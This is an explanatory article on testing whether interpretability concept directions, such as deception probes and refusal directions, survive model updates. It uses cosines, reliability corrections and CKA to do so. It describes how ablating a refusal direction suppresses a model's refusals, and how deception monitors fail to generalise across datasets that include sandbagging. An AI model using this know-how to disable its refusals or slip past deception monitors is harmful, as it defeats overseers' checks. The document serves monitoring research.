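# Testing whether a safety-relevant concept in a neural network stays the same across layers and training checkpoints

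## Concept directions and four ways they can count as the same

Language models compute with long lists of numbers, and some human concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of those lists. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these models, have found candidate directions for truth, refusal, harmfulness and deception. A monitor can use a direction that separates deceptive answers from honest ones to flag deception. Adding a refusal direction to a model's internal state makes the model refuse requests it would otherwise answer, and removing the direction makes it comply. Each direction comes from one layer of one network at one point in training. People then use it at other layers, in later versions and in fine-tuned copies, which is justified only if the direction still represents the same concept there.

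Suppose a team fits a deception detector at layer 20 of its deployed model, and on held-out transcripts the detector ranks deceptive answers above honest ones almost every time. A month later, a further-trained version replaces the model. Labelling new transcripts and fitting a new detector would take weeks. The old detector still runs on the new model because the two models' activation vectors have the same length, but the team wants to know whether deception is still "the same direction". There are several ways to define "the same", and they can give conflicting answers.

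### Activations, layers and checkpoints

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector; both add to it:

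h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this running sum, the *residual stream*, as a channel through which all layers communicate. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. The vector h(ℓ) for a given input and token is the *activation* at layer ℓ.

Activations depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next token over a huge body of text and produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into a chat or reasoning model through fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on human or machine preferences, and reinforcement learning. Next month's model is often a later checkpoint with more post-training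 on the same base. Sometimes it comes from a new pretraining run, which makes the team's prospects much worse.

### Finding a direction

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. A *concept direction* is a vector in activation space along which inputs with and without a property separate. The simplest recipe is the *difference of means*:

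d = (mean of h over inputs with the property) − (mean of h over inputs without it)

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed truth directions this way in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They used true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in, and took the activation at the last token of the prompt. For refusal, they subtracted the mean over 128 harmless requests from the mean over 128 harmful ones. Deception directions come from the same kind of contrast, between honest and deceptive responses.

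A *linear probe* turns a direction into a classifier. In its logistic form it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting means choosing w and b so that p comes out near 1 on examples with the property and near 0 on the rest. Du and colleagues skip the fitting and use d itself as w. The two vectors can differ, since logistic regression is free to discount directions along which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. The usual score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one: 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

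Researchers also use directions to intervene on activations. *Steering* replaces the activation h with h + αd, where α sets the strength. *Ablation* replaces h with h − (h·u)u, where u is d scaled to length 1, which removes the activation's component along d. If steering works, d has some causal effect on behaviour, but Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more. A direction that steers refusal may be one of several structures in the network that affect refusal, and the others may not lie along that direction.

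### When two models share coordinates

A direction is a list of coordinates, so it carries over to another model only if the coordinates mean the same thing there. Between separately trained models they don't, because rotating the activations and the next layer's weights together leaves the layer's output unchanged. For example, suppose an activation is h = (3, 1) and the next layer multiplies it by w = (1, 0), which gives 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives h = (−1, 3) and w = (0, 1), and their product is still 3. But applying the old w to the new h gives −1.

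The same cancellation works at full size. For an activation h written as a row, weights W and a rotation Q, (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, because QQᵀ is the identity. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), the equality holds numerically to about fourteen decimal places, whereas rotating the activations without adjusting the weights changes the function. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved the rule for a whole transformer in *SliceGPT*, a method for shrinking models. Multiplying the input embedding and every matrix that adds to the stream by Q, and every matrix that takes input from the stream (including the output head) by Qᵀ, leaves the predictions identical. This works with RMSNorm, the simpler form of normalisation between layers, because it only rescales a vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. Models with the older LayerNorm,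 which also subtracts the mean, first need their weights rearranged slightly.

As *ARO* (2026) points out, a rotation leaves a network's function exactly unchanged only if the same rotation is applied to the embeddings, all the layers and the output head. So the angle between a direction at layer 12 and a direction at layer 20 of one network is a real property of that network. But an angle between directions in two separately trained networks may reflect only which of many equivalent rotations each training run happened to arrive at.

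Separate training runs do produce different coordinate systems. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, each trained from a different random starting point. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary, on one copy and applied it to the others. From the third layer's output onwards, it reconstructed their activations worse than a constant guess would have. After one rotation was fitted for each pair of models, it explained 85–99% of the variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. However, rotation does not account for the whole difference, since the average correlation between an individual feature's activity in two copies rose from almost zero to only 0.25–0.44.

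Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found something similar in a 12-layer model with 125 million parameters. After aligning two training runs by their output directions, Oskin compared the frames in which each run represented its concepts in the layers before the output. The frames were 89.7° apart, compared with 91.4° for random orientations and about 20° of measurement noise within a single model. The exact symmetry does not account for all of this disagreement, because if the two runs had differed by one shared rotation, aligning the outputs would have aligned the middle layers too.

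Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that individual coordinates have special significance in practice, so the coordinate system is not fully arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the updates to each dimension separately. This doesn't help much when comparing separate runs, because a preference for the axes doesn't determine which axis has which role.

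A fine-tuned model, by contrast, starts from its parent's weights and inherits its coordinates, and short training is unlikely to rotate the whole coordinate system. How well the coordinates are preserved depends on how much training separates the two checkpoints. When McCann applied an autoencoder from step 3,000 of a Pythia run to step 143,000 of the same run, it failed as badly as it had between unrelated models, and a fitted rotation recovered most of the lost performance.

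### Four tests of sameness

Once two sets of activations share coordinates, or an alignment has supplied them, "the same direction" can mean four things.

The simplest is *same angle*. Testing it means fitting the direction separately in each model and computing the cosine between the two results, u and v, which is u·v divided by the product of their lengths. For u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the cosine is 0.8, an angle of about 37°. Estimates from different prompts disagree even within one model, so a cosine between models means little unless it is compared with the cosine between two such estimates from the same model.

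A concept can also count as the same if it keeps the *same relations to other concepts*. Suppose the deception direction is 60° from harmfulness and 90° from sarcasm in the old model, and both angles are unchanged in the new one, although all three directions have turned by 40°. Deception has then changed according to the angle test but not according to its relations. Rotating vectors together preserves the angles between them, so this test can also compare separately trained models.

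*Same readout* means that the old probe still works on the new model. The test is to run the frozen probe on labelled activations from the new model and compute the AUC. If the AUC was 0.98 and is now 0.97, the readout has carried over, at least as a ranking. The alarm threshold needs a separate check, because if every score rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but honest answers can start to set off the alarm.

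To test for *same effect*, researchers can intervene with the old direction in the new model. For example, they can add the old refusal direction on 100 harmless requests and count the refusals. If this raised the count from 1 to 95 in the old model but only raises it from 1 to 8 in the new one, the effect is mostly gone.

These tests can give different results. Suppose every deceptive input has the activation (1, 1) and every honest one has (−1, −1). A probe on the first coordinate separates them perfectly, and so does a probe on the second, although the two probe directions are at right angles. If later layers use only the first coordinate, only changing the activation along the first direction will affect what the model does.

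In real models, some cases are easy to judge and others are harder. Truth is an easy case because all three tests agreed when Du and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its chat version. The two models' truth directions had high cosine similarity. On all six datasets, a probe trained on the base model classified the chat model's activations with accuracy within four percentage points of a probe trained on the chat model itself. Steering with the base model's direction also flipped true/false answers about as well as steering with the chat model's own.

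The tests gave conflicting results for refusal. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from its post-trained descendants. In a version with supervised fine-tuning only, adding the base direction still made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the model's own direction. But ablating the base direction left the model's refusal rate on harmful requests at 99%. In the full chat model, neither intervention had much effect. This may be partly because the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests to begin with, which left little refusal behavior from which to extract a direction.

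Even within a single model, refusal can count as many concepts by angle, one by steering and more than one by ablation. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built eleven refusal directions from different kinds of request, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma-2-9B-IT the cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal. Yet steering along any of the eleven gave almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. This agreement is somewhat weak evidence that the directions are the same, because both refusal rates approached saturation at the steering strengths in the main results, which left little room for differences. The directions differed under ablation. Removing the safety direction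 suppressed safety refusals, but refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained on requests that were incomplete, unsupported or treated the model as a person.

Whether two directions count as the same concept therefore depends on the test, and the intended use should determine which test to apply. The team with the deception alarm needs the readout to carry over with the same threshold, but can tolerate a large angle between the directions. A developer who steers the model needs the steering effect to carry over. A high cosine similarity is easy to compute and is evidence for both, but it doesn't guarantee either.

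### Stages of one computation, versions of one stage

Comparing layers involves the same arithmetic as comparing checkpoints, but the results need a different interpretation because a network works by changing its activations from layer to layer. Layer 20's activation is the sum of layer 12's and the outputs of the layers in between, which can cancel parts of it. If a probe from layer 12 fails at layer 20, the network may have moved the information, or it may have used the information to compute something new and stopped representing it, as when "this request is harmful" is replaced by "refuse".

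Across checkpoints, the old model's layer 20 and the new model's layer 20 are versions of the same stage, and the old one does not feed into the new one. If the input is identical, any difference in their activations comes from the change in the weights. A probe that fails across checkpoints therefore suggests that training has turned the direction, shifted its scale, or led the network to do the same job in another way.

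In Oskin's model, concept directions turned by about 29° from one layer to the next, and they turned largely together. A single rotation, fitted to the general stream of tokens rather than to the concepts, explained 93% of the variance in the concept directions at the next layer, compared with 76% if the directions were assumed not to move. The angle test therefore registers a change at every layer, even though the relations between concepts mostly hold. All layers share the same arbitrary choice of coordinates, so the turn must come from the layers themselves. The same 29° between two separately trained models would not show a real change, because the models don't share coordinates.

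### Whether the label names one thing

All of this assumes that there was one concept to begin with, which looks doubtful for deception. In 2026 one researcher tested probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had built for its own probes, covering role-playing, insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Each probe took the average activation over a response, at a layer a little over a quarter of the way up the model. On held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, the probes averaged an AUC of about 0.9. When they were tested on a different dataset, with the same model and layer, the average over 30 combinations of model and dataset pair was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

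Some of the transfers scored below chance. Probes trained on the role-playing data scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging in all five models, so they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones. Flipping the sign would have given respectable scores, but knowing to flip it requires already having labelled examples of sandbagging.

This result does not establish that role-play and sandbagging involve opposite "deception directions". A 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses and the small models only processed the text, so their activations need not reflect any deception of their own. The formats also differ, with free dialogue in one set and multiple-choice answers in the other. In the follow-up, *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, the same researcher kept the role-playing and sandbagging data and varied which tokens were averaged. For a 3-billion-parameter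 Llama model, the AUC was 0.221 with the whole response and 0.577 with the last four tokens. Putting the answers into a fixed template raised the first figure and lowered the second. The result therefore depends partly on how the activations are averaged.

Deception detectors also generalized poorly beyond their training data in other work, though the drop was smaller. Anthropic trained detectors, which were fine-tuned models rather than linear probes, on half of a set of lie types. Their AUC was 0.95 on those types and about 0.70 to 0.75 on the other half. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a probe's performance depends mostly on the pair of contrasting instructions used to create its training data, and that probes aimed at specific kinds of deception did better.

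There is also evidence for a shared core. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct transferred to three unfamiliar deception datasets almost as well as probes trained directly on those datasets, once the inputs were reduced to a few principal components (the main axes along which the training activations vary). Deception may therefore have a common core across datasets, alongside dataset-specific features that an ordinary probe picks up first. This transfer depends on choosing the right components.

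If the team scores the old probe on fresh transcripts from next month's model, a drop in AUC could come from the new weights, the different text, or perhaps a different kind of deception in that text. To isolate the effect of the weights, the team has to run both models on the same transcripts, with the same labels, and average over the same tokens.

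## Measuring the angle between two concept directions

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, but values in between are hard to interpret on their own. A cosine of 0.5 between the deception directions of two checkpoints could mean that training turned the direction by 60 degrees, or that the team estimated an unchanged direction from too few transcripts. To tell these apart, the team needs to know what cosine to expect between unrelated directions and between two estimates of the same direction.

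### The cosine of unrelated directions

In a high-dimensional space, two random directions u and v are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the coordinates so that u lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of v (scaled to length 1). The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. Since v and −v are equally likely, the cosine averages 0, and its standard deviation is 1/√d. For d = 4096 that is about 0.016, and only about one random pair in 700 has a cosine beyond ±0.05.

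Small cosines can be meaningful. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) compared the difference-of-means vector for each of several emotions and mathematical concepts with the direction that most strongly makes the model write that concept's name. In the two models tested, unrelated directions have cosines of about ±0.017 and ±0.014. The cosines for emotions averaged 0.06 and 0.09, well above chance, even though a cosine of 0.09 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. Most of the cosines for mathematical concepts were near chance.

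However, 1/√d is often too lenient a baseline, because activations do not vary equally in all dimensions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that their data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in an 8192-dimensional space. The cosines between random directions confined to 100 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.1 rather than 0.011, so a cosine of 0.2 would be 2 standard deviations from zero instead of 18. Concept vectors built against the same baseline text also share a large common component. Gangloff removes this component by subtracting the average over all concepts.

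A better baseline is the cosine between different concepts. Gangloff drew sets of 12 concepts and counted how often a concept's vector was closer to the direction for its own name than to the directions for the other eleven names. Guessing would give 8%. In the larger model, the rate for single-token names was 78% for emotions and 28% for mathematical concepts. A team with two checkpoints could similarly check whether the old deception direction is closer to the new deception direction than to the new directions for sarcasm, fiction or harmfulness.

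### The noise floor

An estimated direction is the true direction δ plus an error e that depends on which prompts happened to be in the sample. Perhaps the deceptive transcripts were slightly longer, or more of them were about finance. In high dimensions, the errors from two independent samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to δ. Two estimates of the same direction therefore have a cosine of about

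r = |δ|² / (|δ|² + |e|²)

For a difference of means over N examples per class, |e|² averages 2V/N, where V is the within-class variance summed over all coordinates. Suppose the two class means are 3 apart, every coordinate has variance 1, and N = 128. With 4096 coordinates, |e|² is 64 and r is only 0.12. If the activations vary in just 100 dimensions, |e|² is about 1.6 and r is 0.85. The number of prompts a team needs therefore depends heavily on the effective dimension, and measuring r is safer than assuming it.

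The usual way to measure r is to split the prompts in half, fit the direction on each half and take the cosine between the two. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) calls this cosine the estimator's noise floor, but it acts as a ceiling, because directions from two layers or checkpoints cannot be expected to agree more closely than this. In one of its models, gemma-2-2b, it was 0.760, so a cosine of 0.76 between two layers of that model would be no evidence that the direction had turned. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same check to two directions for the cost of medical errors, one for missed cases and one for false alarms. It splits the patients in half and compares the cosine between the two directions with the split-half values rather than with 1.

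Each half has only half the data, so the split-half cosine understates the reliability of a direction fitted on all the data. Doubling the data halves |e|², and substituting this into the formula for r gives the Spearman–Brown correction, r(full) = 2r/(1 + r). For example, a split-half value of 0.54 becomes 0.70. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies this correction to measurements of how irrelevant context changes a model's answers to each question. With corrected reliabilities of at least 0.75, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still be measured as at least 0.22, so noise alone could not explain correlations near zero.

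### Correcting for unreliable estimates

A single estimate has a cosine of √r with the true direction. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) takes the equivalent rule for test scores from classical test theory: the correlation between an observed score and the true score is the square root of the test's reliability. If two directions have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ and their errors are independent, then

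observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁ × r₂)

Dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives an estimate of the true cosine. Suppose the observed cosine between two checkpoints is 0.50 and both reliabilities are 0.70. The corrected cosine is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. This reduces the estimated angle from 60 degrees to about 44, and the difference is due to noise.

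*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses this correction to compare how 14 small models arrange their truth directions for different categories of fact. After correction, the agreement averaged 0.798 over the 91 pairs of models. The correction is unreliable when the ceiling is low, because dividing by a small ceiling magnifies every error. With a ceiling of 0.20, observed cosines of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 become 0.50, 0.75 and 1.25, and the last is impossible because a cosine cannot exceed 1.

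The correction also assumes that the two estimates have independent errors, which is false if both models were run on the same prompts. If the deceptive transcripts are mostly about finance, both models' "deception" directions will include a finance component, and the cosine will be too high.

The team can run both models on the same transcripts, to isolate the effect of the weights, and still compare directions fitted on different transcripts. It splits the transcripts into halves A and B, fits a direction on each half in each model, and compares old-A with new-B and old-B with new-A. The reliabilities come from comparing old-A with old-B and new-A with new-B. All four cosines use the same amount of data, so the Spearman–Brown step is unnecessary.

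### Bootstrap intervals

Splitting the prompts into halves gives a single value that depends on the split, so a bootstrap is more informative because it gives a distribution. It repeatedly draws prompts at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then refits the direction and recomputes the cosine. The central 95% of the results form an interval. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) draws 200 resamples within each class, refits its detector's weights on each, and compares cosines within one dataset with cosines between datasets. It also runs a separate bootstrap that resamples only the test examples and leaves the detector fixed, which gives an interval for the AUC but does not measure how stable the direction is.

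In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models in three ways and extracted refusal directions from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They resampled the prompts 64 times and reported the cosine similarity of the resulting directions rather than interval end points. The cosines stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen3-8B models, where they were 0.7 to 0.8.

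Those lower values overstate how reliable the direction is, because resamples of the same prompts share the error of the original sample. For a difference of means in high dimensions with no true signal, two resampled directions would still have a cosine of about 0.5 with each other and about 0.71 with the direction from the full sample. A true reliability of 0.70 would appear as a cosine of 0.77 between two resamples. Comparing directions from split halves avoids this shared error.

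Resampling also adds noise to each direction, which pulls cosines between models toward zero. If the observed cosine is 0.50 and both directions have a reliability of 0.70, the bootstrap values will centre on about 0.38, so only the width of the interval is informative.

The bootstrap should also resample independent units. Gangloff resamples mathematical structures instead of pairs of structures, because pairs that share a structure depend on the same texts, and resampling them individually would make the intervals too narrow. If a refusal dataset contains ten paraphrases of each request, the team should resample requests and keep each request's paraphrases together.

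### Conventions that change the cosine

Some methods leave the sign of a direction undetermined. Vicidomini takes the main axis of the differences between paired true and false statements. This axis is the same whichever statement in each pair is labelled true, so a separate choice decides which end counts as "true". If that choice differs between two models, their cosine could be −0.9 for essentially the same axis.

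Taking the absolute value of the cosine removes the ambiguity in sign but can hide real reversals. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini found a cosine of −0.415 between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. The affirmative direction had an AUC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually scored true negated statements below false ones. It is better to set the sign using labelled examples in each model and keep that sign when computing the cosine.

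Many pipelines divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, which can also change the angle between probes. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and two probes have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) after scaling. Their cosine is 0, but in the original units the same probes have weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. Two checkpoints usually have different standard deviations, so the team should convert both probes back to the original units before comparing them.

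Finally, the two directions have to be of the same kind. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a distinction that Haufe and colleagues introduced in neuroimaging in 2014. A linear probe is a *filter*, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, while a difference of means is a *pattern*, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The angle between them can be large even when both come from the same data. If the concept shifts both of the coordinates above by 1, the pattern is (1, 1), but the best filter gives little weight to the noisy second coordinate and is proportional to (1, 0.01). The angle between them is 44 degrees, although neither the model nor the concept has changed.

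### Why a large rotation can cost little accuracy

Suppose the estimate is clean and the direction really has turned by 30 degrees. How much worse the old probe will be is easiest to calculate for two round clouds of activations, one honest and one deceptive, with standard deviation 1 in every direction and means 3 apart. The best probe points from one mean to the other. If the probe is turned by an angle θ, the mean scores of the two clouds are only 3 cos θ apart, but the spread of scores within each cloud is still 1 because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) derives the rule that the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, which is about 87% at 30 degrees.

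The AUC depends on the difference between the scores of a random deceptive example and a random honest one. This difference has mean 3 cos θ and standard deviation √2, so

AUC = Φ(3 cos θ / √2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Replacing the 3 with other separations gives the following values:

| Turn of the probe | Share of separation kept | AUC, means 1 apart | AUC, means 3 apart | AUC, means 5 apart |
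|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.760 | 0.983 | >0.999 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.730 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.638 | 0.856 | 0.961 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.549 | 0.644 | 0.730 |

A turn of 30 degrees barely changes the AUC, because the cosine falls slowly at small angles and a well-separated concept can lose some separation before the AUC drops much. This fits the finding that rotations of 17 to 35 degrees in successor models had no clear relation to changes in how well probes transferred.

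The AUC understates the loss for a probe that must raise few false alarms. With means 3 standard deviations apart and a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, the original probe catches 75% of deceptive ones. After a 30-degree rotation it catches 61%, and after 60 degrees 20%, even if the team resets the threshold each time to keep false alarms at 1%.

### When the clouds are not round

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so turning a probe by the same angle can barely affect its performance or remove nearly all of it. Suppose the means are still 3 apart along the first coordinate, but the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and carries no information about deception. A probe turned 30 degrees toward the second coordinate keeps 87% of the separation between the means, but the spread of its scores rises from 1 to about 5, so its AUC drops from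 0.983 to 0.64.

Dimensions with little variance cause the opposite problem. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the second only 0.1, and two probes have weights (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their cosine is −0.6, an angle of 127 degrees. But the second coordinate varies too little to affect either score much, so the two probes rank inputs almost identically. Real models have thousands of such dimensions. A probe's weights on them have little effect on its scores and can be mostly noise, yet the plain cosine counts them as much as any others.

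The *Mahalanobis cosine* corrects for this by weighting directions by how much the data vary along them:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If Σ is the identity matrix, as when the activations form a single round cloud, the formula reduces to the plain cosine. In general, it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores, so a team can compute it by running both probes on the same activations and correlating the scores. In the last example, the correlation is 0.999.

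Ying and colleagues tested this measure on Llama-3.3-70B with datasets covering different kinds of truth and lying, including factual statements, ethical judgements, role-play and sycophantic lies (changing an answer to agree with the user). They trained a probe on each dataset, then checked how well the cosine between two probes predicted the AUC of one probe on the other's dataset. The Mahalanobis cosine predicted the AUC with an R² of 0.98, meaning that a linear fit explained 98% of the variance in the AUCs. The plain cosine had an R² of 0.56 and was near zero for most pairs of probes, whether they transferred well (an AUC of 0.99 from definitions to empirical facts) or badly (0.60 from sycophantic lies to definitions).

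A follow-up paper, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), shows mathematically why the relation between the Mahalanobis cosine and AUC is nearly linear. Let s be the separation a transferred probe achieves on the new data, divided by the spread of its scores. If the scores in each class are normally distributed, the AUC is Φ(s/√2). If the classes are also balanced and the best possible probe separates them very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is about s/√(4 + s²). Both curves flatten as s grows, and their bends nearly cancel when one is plotted against the other. At s = 1.5 the cosine is 0.60 and the AUC is 0.86; at s = 3 they are 0.83 and 0.98. The relation held in every setting tested, across three models, several layers, and tasks unrelated to truth, with R² above 0.93, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the plain cosine.

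In the follow-up, R² depended on the details of the calculation. It fell to 0.83 when Σ contained only the variation within each class, and to 0.79 for difference-of-means directions, which most refusal work uses. Scaling each coordinate separately, which ignores the correlations between coordinates, cut R² from 0.936 to 0.002 on general language tasks.

The measure also doesn't save any labelling, because it needs a reference probe trained on labelled data from the new setting. With those labels, the team could compute the old probe's AUC directly. The measure is more useful for explaining a result, for example by showing that two probes with a plain cosine near zero still give similar scores.

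Both papers established the relation across datasets within one model. Using it between checkpoints needs its own test, because each checkpoint has its own covariance matrix. The new model's Σ is the natural choice for predicting whether the old probe will still work, since the probe will run on the new model's activations. The old model's Σ instead measures whether the new probe would have given the same scores as the old one before the update. The two results can differ greatly. In the example with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2), suppose training raises the standard deviation of the second coordinate from 0.1 to 10. The Mahalanobis cosine is 0.999 with the old covariance and −0.6 with the new one. A direct test would take many pairs of checkpoints with labelled data, compute the cosine with each covariance, and check which one better predicts the AUC of the old probe on the new model.

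## Comparing whole activation spaces with centered kernel alignment

The angle and the Mahalanobis cosine compare one pair of directions at a time, and fitting those directions takes labelled examples. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the activations of two layers on the same inputs, without labels or fitted directions, and returns one score, normally between 0 and 1. A concept can disappear completely from layer 20 after an update even if the old and new versions of the layer score 0.99, so a high score is not enough to conclude that nothing important has changed.

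### The calculation

Suppose the team runs the same 1,000 transcripts through both models and records one activation per transcript at layer 20. The old model's activations form the rows of a matrix X, and the new model's form the rows of Y. The team subtracts each column's mean, so the average activation is zero. It then takes the dot product of every pair of centered activations within each model, which gives a 1,000-by-1,000 table per model. A large positive entry means two transcripts differ from the average in a similar way. CKA is the cosine between the two tables when each is treated as one long vector.

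The usual formula gives the same number without building the tables:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The shortcut works because multiplying the two tables entry by entry and summing the results gives the same total as taking the dot product of every column of X with every column of Y, squaring each one, and summing the squares.

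Rotating a model's activations leaves every dot product unchanged, so it doesn't affect CKA. Multiplying all the activations by 5 multiplies the whole table of dot products by 25, but the cosine removes that factor. CKA can therefore compare separately trained models, whose coordinates don't match, and layers of different widths. It resembles the "same relations" test, except that it compares relations between inputs rather than between concepts.

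Stretching some directions more than others changes the CKA score. For example, if four inputs have activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the new model triples the first coordinate, CKA falls to 0.78. A frozen probe that uses the sign of either coordinate still classifies all four inputs as before.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, made CKA popular for comparing neural networks, although the linear version is equivalent to the RV coefficient, a statistic from the 1970s. They wanted a score that changes when some directions in activation space are stretched more than others. The main alternative, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), ignores such stretching because it gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation. They proved that any measure with this property gives every full-rank set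 of activations the same score once the layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. They also argued that the relative amounts of variation along different directions carry information, because networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components. In their experiments, CKA matched corresponding layers of separately trained networks where earlier measures failed.

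### Deleting a concept

Keeping the relative sizes of directions has a cost. Suppose a layer's activations have variance 100 along one axis and variance 1 along a second, uncorrelated axis, and only the second carries information about deception. An update sets the second coordinate to zero on every input and changes nothing else. Every probe for deception is now useless, since there is nothing left to read. Dividing all the matrices by the number of inputs, which cancels in the ratio, gives

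CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 0.99995

The Procrustes distance, explained in the next section, is more sensitive to this deletion but is still small. If the update had deleted the first axis instead, CKA would have been 0.01, even though deception would be as easy to read as before. So neither a high CKA nor a low one is enough to establish whether a particular concept survived.

The deleted axis has little influence because CKA weights each axis by its variance squared, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 here. Rescaling every axis to variance 1 would not solve the problem in a real model. With d uncorrelated axes of equal variance, deleting one gives a CKA of √((d−1)/d), which is 0.9999 for d = 4096. Any score that averages over thousands of directions will likewise change very little when one is deleted.

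Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a similar test on BERT, an early language model. They deleted the principal components of a layer's activations, starting with the smallest, and tracked how well a linear probe could still classify the sentiment of film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once it lowered the similarity below that of two BERT models trained from different random seeds. In the last layer, CKA reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance reached its threshold after they had deleted about 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

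The threshold in this test is lenient. Models from separate training runs usually differ much more than a model and its fine-tuned copy, so a team comparing two checkpoints could treat a much smaller drop in similarity as a warning. But the deleted-axis example shows that even a strict threshold might not be enough.

CKA did better when Ding and colleagues compared layers. Across 120 layers from ten BERT models, they checked whether layers with a greater measured distance from a reference layer also differed more from it in probe accuracy. The rank correlation for CKA was 0.88 on one task and 0.91 on another, slightly higher than for the Procrustes distance. When they varied the number of deleted components instead, CKA's correlation fell to 0.75, against 0.86 for Procrustes. On two harder test sets of unusual sentences, every measure's correlation with accuracy was below 0.25. CKA seems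 useful for detecting broad changes in what a layer does but unreliable for narrow ones.

### An average over possible probes

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that linear CKA equals a normalised average of how well two systems' linear readouts agree over many possible tasks. This is a good reason to think CKA measures something relevant to probes.

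In a simple version of their setup, a coin flip labels each transcript +1 or −1. Each model then gets its own readout direction, Xᵀz or Yᵀz, where z is the list of labels. This direction is the sum of the activations labelled +1 minus the sum of those labelled −1, so with equal numbers of each it is proportional to the difference-of-means direction. Applying each direction to its own model's activations gives two lists of scores, whose dot product measures how far the two readouts agree. CKA is exactly the average of this agreement over all possible sets of labels, divided by the square root of the product of the two models' average agreements with themselves.

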